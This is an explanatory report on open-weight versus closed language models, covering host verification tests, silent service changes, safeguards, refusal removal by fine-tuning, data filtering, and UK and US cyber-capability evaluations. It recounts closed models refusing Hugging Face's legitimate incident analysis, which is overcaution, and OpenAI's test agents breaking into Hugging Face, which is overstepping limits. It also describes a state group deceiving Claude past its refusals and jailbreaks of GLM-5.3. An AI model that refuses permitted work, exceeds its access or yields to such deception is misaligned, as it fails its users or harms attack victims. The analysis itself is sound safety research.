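Suppose the trusted copy answers a question "red" 70% of the time and "blue" 30%, while the host's model answers "red" 90% and "blue" 10%. Two trusted answers match 58% of the time, two of the host's match 82%, and an answer from each matches 66%. The distance is 0.58 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08, and it would be zero if the two models had the same probabilities. For longer answers, the test counts the positions at which two answers agree. Small samples differ by chance, so the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and see how often a distance at least this large appears. If it almost never does, the host is probably serving something different.

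Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, using 25 prompts and ten answers to each. The median chance of detecting a change was 77.4%. The test was weak at detecting weights rounded from 32 bits to 16. When they replaced one model with another, it detected every swap except some between Llama models, which it detected about three-quarters of the time.

In "Model Equality Testing", Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin checked whether hosted Llama models gave the same outputs as the weights Meta released. In summer 2024 they tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine companies, for less than a dollar each, and 11 failed. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's. The outputs of Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. All of Together's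 endpoints passed. Liang is a co-founder of Together, which the paper discloses.

A failed test does not show what the host changed or whether its answers are worse. The distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in how far apart hosts scored on a coding test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test's detection rate for quantization of smaller models was usually about 5%, no better than chance, and that different serving software could cause false alarms. Parikh cites another study in which a prompt added by the host made the test reject honest hosts 67% of the time.

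Parikh's method sends a hosted model prompts that call for one-word answers, such as "Name a smell", and finds which of 94 known models usually gives the most similar answers. With forty answers, it identifies the right model 92.5% of the time. In October 2026, Parikh tested 96 endpoints for 13 open-weight models on OpenRouter, and 92 matched the model they were listed as serving.

One of the other four endpoints was listed as Llama 4 Maverick but was almost certainly serving Google's Gemma 4. Two of its three replies identified it as Gemma, and the token counts it billed matched Gemma's exactly. The host replied that it was running Meta's official release but did not explain the token counts, and the endpoint later disappeared from OpenRouter. Another was probably Kimi K2.5 with reasoning turned off, and the remaining two are unexplained.

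Outright substitution therefore looks rare on OpenRouter. However, 18 of the 92 matching endpoints gave measurably different answers from other hosts of the same model, and this method cannot show whether those answers were worse. It would also miss a host that compresses the right model, as long as the host's answers stay closer to that model's answers than to any other model's.

### Moonshot's checks on other hosts

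Developers have a reason to check hosts because customers may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot released K2 Vendor Verifier in 2025 because performance was "inconsistent across API vendors", according to Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025). The tool sends a host a fixed set of conversations and compares the host's tool calls with those from Moonshot's API (EvalScope, *K2-Vendor-Verifier*). This test exposed the vLLM faults.

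Moonshot released a broader version with Kimi K2.6. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists six checks, covering decoding settings, reading text in images, other image questions, long mathematics answers, tool calls and a full coding task. The mathematics answers are long because short ones can hide cache faults and damage from quantization. Running all six checks took about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers. Moonshot reports "widespread" differences between its API and other hosts, but the announcement gives scores only for its own service. Moonshot promises a public ranking of the others.

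The tool compares hosts with Moonshot's own service, which competes with them. That matters little for malformed tool calls, which are errors by any standard. But Moonshot's service also relabels old tool calls before the model reads them and uses the Enforcer, neither of which comes with the weights. So a host can run the published model correctly and still score below Moonshot. Moonshot is working with the vLLM team to add the Enforcer, which would make the comparison fairer.

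### Changes in closed services

Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model, so they can only compare a service's answers with its earlier ones. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's results on recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60% between March and June 2023. OpenAI had labelled these as different versions, so the result shows how much an update can change a model but isn't evidence that OpenAI changed one secretly.

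Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for unannounced changes to hosted models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints at ten companies and recorded the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens. They flagged a suspected change when one day's average probabilities differed sharply from the next day's. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The combined rate for xAI, OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure was about 0.3 suspected changes per endpoint per year, compared with about 1.1 for the other companies.

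These results are evidence against closed services always being less stable, at least for OpenAI. But Chauvin and colleagues set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, and they could not confirm what had changed. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method also works only where a service returns probabilities, and 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter did so. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the text of the answers, and its tests covered 131 endpoints.

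Version pinning may partly explain OpenAI's stability. It lets customers request a dated version of a model, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, instead of a general name that can later point to a newer version. Customers still have to trust that the weights behind a dated name stay the same, and the company may change the hardware, the number format or the instructions it adds.

Parikh found evidence that text was being added to prompts. A question billed as 12 input tokens with GPT-4o was billed as 1,247 with Grok 4.7, and most of the extra text came from a cache, so it was the same each time. GPT-5.5 gave the current date although the prompt did not include it, and the extra text was not billed. Parikh could not tell who had added the text because the requests went through OpenRouter. Added instructions can change a model's behaviour without any change to its weights. In 2025 this happened three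 times to the version of Grok on X, and xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the other.

Cryptographic proofs could show which model produced an answer, but they need the company's cooperation. Chauvin and colleagues report that a proof takes several minutes to make even for a model with 13 billion weights. They also note that a company could recognise test requests and answer them consistently while changing how it answers all other requests.

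### Open weights and reproducible research

Michaelov and colleagues argue that these problems make closed models unsuitable for most research about language models. The company may change or retire the version that a study used. Researchers also cannot tell whether a result came from the model or from a filter, a hidden prompt or another part of the service. And most closed services withhold the probabilities and internal calculations that many studies need. For example, the text of a single answer does not show whether a model assigns a higher probability to a camper making a pillow by stuffing a sweater with leaves than with water.

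| Research goal | Closed model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Enough | Enough |
| Measure or compare models | Only in principle | Enough |
| Explain behaviour from a model's answers | Only in principle | Enough |
| Explain behaviour from its internal workings | Not enough | Sometimes enough |

Open weights are not enough to answer questions about training data. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for finding solutions that people can check, such as mathematical proofs, and for studying how products affect their users. Some researchers object that only closed models have the strongest abilities. Michaelov and colleagues reply that readers should not accept claims about those abilities without evidence that the test was reliable. This standard is too strict for large differences in ability, because a 20-point lead that several groups find on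 different days is unlikely to come from a hidden prompt.

The 34 changes in Chauvin and colleagues' data and the mislabelled Maverick endpoint contradict the claim that companies hosting open-weight models "all resolve the versioning problem". The developer's own service can change too. *KBF* (2026) repeatedly tested 11 endpoints and found that one, for Alibaba's Qwen3.5, had changed by the ninth week. The same change appeared on Alibaba's official API. Researchers can be sure of a fixed model only if they run the weights themselves or can check a host's model against the weights.

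The same weights can produce different words each time they are run, because batches and chips affect the arithmetic. Researchers can control this on their own machines by fixing the chip, the software and the batch size, or by using kernels that give the same result at any batch size, as He and Thinking Machines Lab proposed. Most studies don't need identical output. A study that averages many answers can be repeated closely enough if other researchers have the weights and the original settings.

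Researchers also need the right supporting files. Moonshot corrected Kimi K2's chat template on Hugging Face after publishing the model, so two researchers could have the same weights but different templates. With the older template, most tool calls on vLLM would fail. Michaelov and colleagues recommend recording when and where a model was obtained, along with the hardware, software and code used in the experiment.

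## Safeguards on the server and safeguards in the weights

A host can change a model's instructions or filters without telling its customers. This makes research harder, but it also lets the developer of a proprietary model block harmful uses of it. The developer can check customers, requests and answers, and tighten any of these checks later. The developer of an open-weight model has to build safeguards into the weights before publishing them, and anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove those safeguards.

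### The checks a request passes through

Before a customer sends a prompt, a host can ask for a phone number, a payment card or proof of identity, refuse customers from certain countries, and look for signs that someone it has banned is back under another name. These checks cost little, but people can get past them with borrowed or stolen details.

A host can also decide which customers get which model. It might offer its strongest model to a biology laboratory that has proved its identity and a weaker one to everyone else. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as coarse because it applies to whole accounts and whole models. A laboratory that needs the model's advanced virology knowledge also gets its hacking skills, and a customer who fails the vetting gets a weaker model for every task.

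A request may first go to a classifier, a second and usually much smaller model that sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless. If the request passes, the main model may still refuse it. Developers train the model to refuse by showing it harmful requests, rewarding refusals and adjusting its weights accordingly. Of these checks, only the trained refusal is in the main model's weights. Another classifier can then read the answer and stop it partway, which helps when an innocent-looking request leads to a harmful answer.

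Because dangerous requests are rare, most of the requests a classifier blocks may be harmless. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them dangerous. A classifier that catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the others will stop 95 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. The host can set the classifier to block fewer requests, but then more of the dangerous ones will get through.

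After replying, the host may keep a log of the request, the reply and the account. It can search its logs for patterns of misuse across days or accounts that no single request reveals. It can then ban the accounts involved, warn the victims and retrain its classifiers on what it found, which protects every customer at once.

### An espionage campaign on Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case in which later checks caught misuse that the first ones had missed. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the agent against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

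The group got past Claude's trained refusals by misleading it about who was asking and why. Each task also looked legitimate on its own, so checking requests one at a time would catch little. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began building systems to detect such campaigns earlier.

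By the time Anthropic acted, the group had broken into a handful of its targets. The company gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot tell how long it went unnoticed. Anthropic is also the only source for most of this account, and a host can report only the misuse it finds. Even so, its logs and bans allowed Anthropic to end the group's use of those accounts and warn organisations that might not have known they were targets. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no host would have noticed the traffic, and the victims would have had to detect the attack themselves.

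### When the safeguards stop the defenders

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face had to detect the attack itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose agents they were, describes the investigation. Hugging Face wanted language models to use a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys.

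Hugging Face first tried to do the analysis with leading closed models through their APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), the company later reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable and that they refused a large part of the work. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. This also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

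Better classifiers would only partly solve this problem, because an investigator and an attacker may send the same malicious code. They differ in who they are and what they plan to do with the answer. A host can learn some of that by vetting customers, but it would have to do so before an incident, since a company under attack at the weekend may not have time to apply. Hugging Face recommends that defenders also keep a capable model ready to run themselves. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

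Following that advice need not be expensive. At the price Peng and colleagues used for the four chips that ran GLM-5.2 at Pegatron, three days of continuous use would cost about $1,150. The company would still need to find chips at short notice and have staff who could set up the model, which is easier for Hugging Face than for most victims.

The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, said there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He cited a developer who said that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs for $250 after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. Nobody has independently tested the developer's claim. Sacks has a point where an open model does the job equally well, because a refusal then inconveniences legitimate users and barely slows attackers. If the closed model is better,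 refusing denies attackers the better tool. Epoch AI still finds open-weight models behind on cyber tasks, so the closed models' refusals probably have some value there.

Safeguards have other drawbacks. Classifiers take computing time because they process much of the same text as the main model, and users wait longer if the host holds back an answer until a classifier has checked it. Roland and colleagues note that developers must retune refusals and classifiers for every release. Logging also reduces privacy, since a host that wants to find patterns has to store text that its customers may consider confidential.

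### Which safeguards survive a release

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the checks on its own servers no longer cover everyone who uses the model. An outside host can add its own checks, but people who run the model themselves have only the checks they choose.

| Safeguard | Closed model on its developer's service | Open-weight model at an outside host | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
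| Account checks and tiered access | The developer sets them | The host can set them, but a customer it refuses can go elsewhere | None |
| Input and output classifiers | The developer runs them | The host can add them | Only if the user installs them |
| Trained refusals | In weights that customers cannot reach | In the downloaded file, which the host can alter | In the downloaded file, which the user can alter |
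| Logs and bans | They cover everyone who uses the service | They cover only that host's customers | None |
| Later fixes | They reach every customer | The host decides whether to install them | The user decides |

An outside host could in principle protect its service almost as well as a closed developer, but it has less reason to, because checks cost money and customers can easily switch. A person banned by one host can try another that offers the same model. Requests that arrive through a router such as OpenRouter are harder to trace to a person, since the host may see only the router's account. Still, police or regulators can identify and question a host, which they can't do with an anonymous person who has downloaded the weights.

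A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer has few ways to enforce it. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose licence prohibited military use. Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

### How easily trained refusals come off

Trained refusals are the only one of these safeguards included in the downloaded weights, and they are fragile. A model learns most of its knowledge in the first and longest stage of training, and developers teach it to refuse afterwards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" that hides them, and a little more fine-tuning can bring them back.

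O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, report that other researchers have consistently undone the existing protections in open-weight models with several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. In each step, the software processes a small batch of text and adjusts the weights once. O'Brien's team ran a much longer attack of 10,000 steps on a model with 6.9 billion weights, which took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips. At that pace, several hundred steps would take less than an hour. Fine-tuning a model the size of GLM-5.2 would need far more hardware but would still cost very little compared with training it.

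Most people who want a model without safeguards don't need to remove them themselves. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with the safeguards removed, including hundreds made from OpenAI's gpt-oss. These numbers are weak evidence of harm, since many people may download such models because they are tired of refusals to harmless questions.

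Companies can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which users damaged a model's protections while fine-tuning it for ordinary purposes, and standard tests often missed the damage. A business that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents should therefore test again whether the model refuses harmful requests before offering it to customers.

### Training a model to resist tampering

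One response is to make the protection harder to undo. In circuit breaking, developers train the model so that harmful text scrambles its internal calculations, while harmless text leaves them almost unchanged. Developers can also imitate an attacker during training by disturbing those calculations to bring out harmful answers, then teach the model not to give them. O'Brien and colleagues compared both methods with their own.

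Both methods suppressed dangerous knowledge well when the tester could only send prompts, but not when the tester could change the weights. Even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles unrelated to the suppressed subject quickly undid circuit breaking. O'Brien and colleagues left out another well-known method, TAR, because it was expensive and delicate to use. Earlier studies had found that it also resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent.

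### Leaving dangerous subjects out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues instead tested keeping a dangerous subject out of the training data, so that there is no hidden knowledge for fine-tuning to bring back. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with texts about biological weapons and some without.

To build their filter, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model list specialised terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. A simple search then kept every training document with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the main training set. A small classifier could read the rest and decide which to remove. This filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training needed. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed all of the remaining 8%.

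O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The questions came from a public multiple-choice test on which picking the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for a random guess. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a harder version in which the model judged each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge slightly more. Tests of general knowledge and common sense showed no clear loss from filtering.

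The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as the other methods withstood. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, since an attacker who can run 100 can easily run more. They think finding good training text may be the main obstacle. The test and documents they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. But they have not measured how much of this material an attacker would need.

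A model can also use facts from its prompt that it never learned in training. When O'Brien and colleagues put a summary of the relevant scientific paper in the prompt, the filtered models could answer questions about it. Adding circuit breaking made these models much worse at using the summary, but no defence withstood a combination of fine-tuning and supplied text. An agent with a search engine could find such papers itself, but so could the person running it, so the danger depends on how much the model adds by explaining and connecting them.

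Filtering training data seems to work for knowledge but much less well for behaviour. When other researchers removed abusive and other harmful text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn rudeness or willingness to help with a crime from almost any text, because neither requires precise facts. They also tried teaching a model false biology, which worked no better than filtering alone and often increased its score on the dangerous questions.

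All of these experiments used small models that could not compete with other open models of similar size, and none had been trained as a chatbot. The results are good evidence that knowledge left out of training is harder to restore than knowledge suppressed afterwards. They are weaker evidence about a frontier model, which might infer some of the missing facts from related subjects. Filtering has another drawback for open release, because vaccine researchers who download the model get the same gaps as everyone else.

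### Keeping dangerous knowledge in removable parts

In July 2026, Roland and colleagues at AE Studio and Anthropic published GRAM, a method that could give the vaccine researcher a different version of the model. Before training, they add a small group of extra units to every layer of the model for each sensitive subject. On ordinary text, the model learns in the usual way. On virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology group to make predictions, but the training changes mainly the virology group. The virology knowledge collects in that group, which the developer can later delete.

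With four such groups, a developer can make 16 versions of the model, one for each combination of subjects kept and removed. Filtering would need a separate training run for every version. The developer could publish the weights without the sensitive groups and keep the complete model on its own servers for customers it has vetted.

Roland and colleagues first tried GRAM on children's stories sorted into 48 topics, using a model with 26 million weights. Deleting the group for one topic gave almost the same result as training a model that had never read stories on that topic. They then trained models with 800 million weights on web pages, code and scientific papers, plus smaller sets of data on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code, each about 0.25% as large as the general text. Deleting a group again worked almost as well as filtering, and the models resisted malicious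 fine-tuning about equally well. A method that tries to remove knowledge after training did badly, because fine-tuning restored nearly all of it.

GRAM may have an advantage over filtering when developers cannot label all their data, and nobody can reliably label every page in a training set of billions. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the text, filtering let unlabelled virology into training with everything else, while GRAM still drew much of it into the right group.

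The largest models in the study had 5 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 560 times as many. Roland and colleagues score a model by the fraction of training that an ordinary model of the same size needed to perform equally well, so 0.5 means that it performs as the ordinary model did halfway through. By this measure, larger models lost more of their knowledge of the deleted subject, but in absolute terms they still had more of it than smaller ones. A very large model could therefore score well and still retain enough knowledge to help someone plan an attack.

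The study measured how well models predict text, which is only a rough guide to whether they can help with a real task. Roland and colleagues have not yet worked out how to turn a GRAM model into a chatbot. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that some dangerous skills may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them. Hacking looks like a difficult case, because finding a fault in a program takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. Virology is probably easier to separate, since more of it depends on specific facts.

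Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and says it may never do so. But AE Studio presents the method in its newsletter as a way to make open-weight releases safer, and in July Anthropic called it promising for that purpose. In the same statement, Anthropic argued that guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to open weights. Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits if people accept this argument, but the fine-tuning results above support it.

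### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that somebody would remove the model's safeguards and tried to find out how dangerous the result could be. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the solver must find text hidden in a vulnerable system.

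OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company considered in deciding whether to release the models. The first was whether fine-tuning could bring the model to "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's internal rules require stronger safeguards. OpenAI concluded that it could not, even with the company's own training tools. The fine-tuned model also did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which was itself below that level. The second question was whether the release would greatly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that gpt-oss might add slightly to biological capabilities.

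This test is more useful than a count of refused requests because it measures what the model can do once its refusals are removed. Its main weakness is that it only shows what OpenAI's researchers could get out of the model in the time they had. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own attacks, which may not have found the worst possible result. OpenAI has the tools and expertise to test the model rigorously, but people who download the weights can keep trying for years with newer methods.

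Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI decided to publish the weights without external oversight and judged that decision against a changing standard. The first objection is partly wrong. METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, and other outside experts reviewed OpenAI's fine-tuning method before the release. But METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights, and OpenAI made the final decision.

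The second objection is stronger. OpenAI's second question compares each new model with existing open-weight models, so every release raises the baseline for the next one. A series of small increases could each pass this comparison and still add up to a large one. The "High" threshold limits that drift at OpenAI, but it does not bind other developers. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

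## How much risk a public release adds

OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss partly because other open-weight models could already do most of what it could. That reasoning rests on marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow. A model that writes convincing scam emails adds little risk if scammers already write good ones. But a model can still add risk when the dangerous information it provides is already on the internet, by making that information much easier to use.

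### Six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to judge marginal risk for one kind of misuse at a time. They adapted it from computer security. An analyst works through six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Work out what those people can already do without open-weight models.
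3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Estimate how much harm the release adds, given those tools and defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the added harm.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a type of fraud costs its victims $100 million a year. Releasing a new model would raise that to $130 million if nobody reacted. Banks respond with better checks, which cost $4 million a year and bring the losses down to $112 million. The release then adds $16 million a year, made up of $12 million in extra losses and $4 million for the checks. Real analyses rarely have figures this precise and mostly make the comparison in words.

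The added risk also depends on what the developer would do instead of publishing the weights. If it would sell access through an API, the added risk depends partly on how well the API's safeguards work. The espionage group that Anthropic caught in 2025 got past Claude's refusals, so closed models can be misused too.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven published studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They also analyzed two cases themselves. They judged the added risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open image models run on ordinary laptops, people can fine-tune them to depict a particular person, and there had already been victims. They judged it low for finding flaws in software, because attackers already had free tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it crashes, and defenders could also use the new models.

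That low rating depended on two stated assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Both were reasonable in early 2024. By 2026 open-weight models had become much better at attacking software, and several groups had measured the improvement.

The framework was not meant to be the only basis for deciding whether to publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues note that it doesn't weigh the risks against the benefits and can't cover harms nobody has thought of.

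### What the British and American testers found

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which AISI considered most likely to lead the open-weight models when they came out.

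AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. Somebody with a technical background but little security experience could do eighteen of the tasks, and eight needed an expert with more than ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

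AISI also tested whole attacks on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. The headline gap of four to seven months combines the two GLM-5.2 results. AISI had found a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, but it did not publish those tests, so outsiders cannot check how similar they were to the GLM-5.2 tests.

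The headline result slightly overstates the ability of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. On the simulated network, it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model even when it came out. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results, because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

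The open-weight models were much cheaper for similar results. These are AISI's estimates from the developers' list prices in July:

| Work | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One attack run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| The same run | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
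| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 |

DeepSeek has since raised its prices, so the cost figures would now be higher, though still low. An attacker willing to try a hundred targets benefits more from a low price than one who cares about a single target.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, reached almost the same result with its own tests. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI rated the model's hacking skill as similar to that of Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and its general ability as about equal to that of GPT-5.2, which is six months older.

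CAISI combines many tests into one score with a method from school examinations. The method gives every model an ability, θ, and every task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. If its ability is one point higher, the chance is about 73%. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, so CAISI can compare models even if they did not all attempt the same tasks. CAISI's charts use a different scale, on which an extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, raising a 50% chance to about 91%.

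An average can still hide large differences. CAISI's tests include ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and offered only to selected defenders. CAISI switched off the closed models' classifiers for this comparison, so the scores don't measure what a member of the public could get from those models.

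GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the ten ExploitBench tasks on which CAISI checked for refusals. It refused most of a separate set of requests that stated a malicious purpose, but an attacker can leave the purpose out or alter the weights as described in the previous section.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together before its weights came out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, reports that K3 was better than GLM-5.2 and well behind the leading closed models. On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs. But it never ran its own code on any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while the best closed models did so on 20 of them on average.

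*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites this as a sign that alarm over open-weight models may exceed the threat. That was a fair reading of K3, but Z.ai announced a stronger open-weight model three weeks after the agencies published their results.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and began offering it through its own coding products and API. The company said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that selected security partners got access in controlled environments. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, said that as far as they knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for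 delaying open weights.

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives the scores behind the decision:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: triggering known flaws in source code | 84.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: building attacks on V8 | 54.4% | 24.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved out of 869, six-hour budget | 130 | 39 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

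GLM-5.3's first place on CyberGym made the headlines, but all five models score within eight points of each other there, so the test no longer separates them well. On the other two tests, GLM-5.3 is far ahead of earlier open-weight models and still clearly behind the best closed ones.

GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 came entirely from further training of the same base model. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, and says that its hacking ability grew faster than expected. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2's weights only two months earlier. Tests of GLM-5.2 on its release day were therefore a poor guide to how capable it could become with more training. In principle, someone else could have continued training from the published weights, though few organisations have the chips and training environments to do so.

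On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the launch and warned that open-weight models that hack nearly as well as the best models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells competing models, and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face a month before. The weights were not yet public on 18 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai's two-week period ended on 28 August, and the company has since put the weights on Hugging Face, where the model card shows more than 410,000 downloads in a month.

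Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026). The paper reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. It concludes that the release significantly increases what malicious actors can do, while acknowledging that the release also helps defenders. The paper also quotes a 17 September assessment by CAISI as calling GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

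*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. Researchers working with GLM-5.3 also found new flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page.

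Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that open weights are dangerous, but also in showing that its own model is better. The near tie it reported on ExploitBench goes against the second interest, which makes the result more believable.

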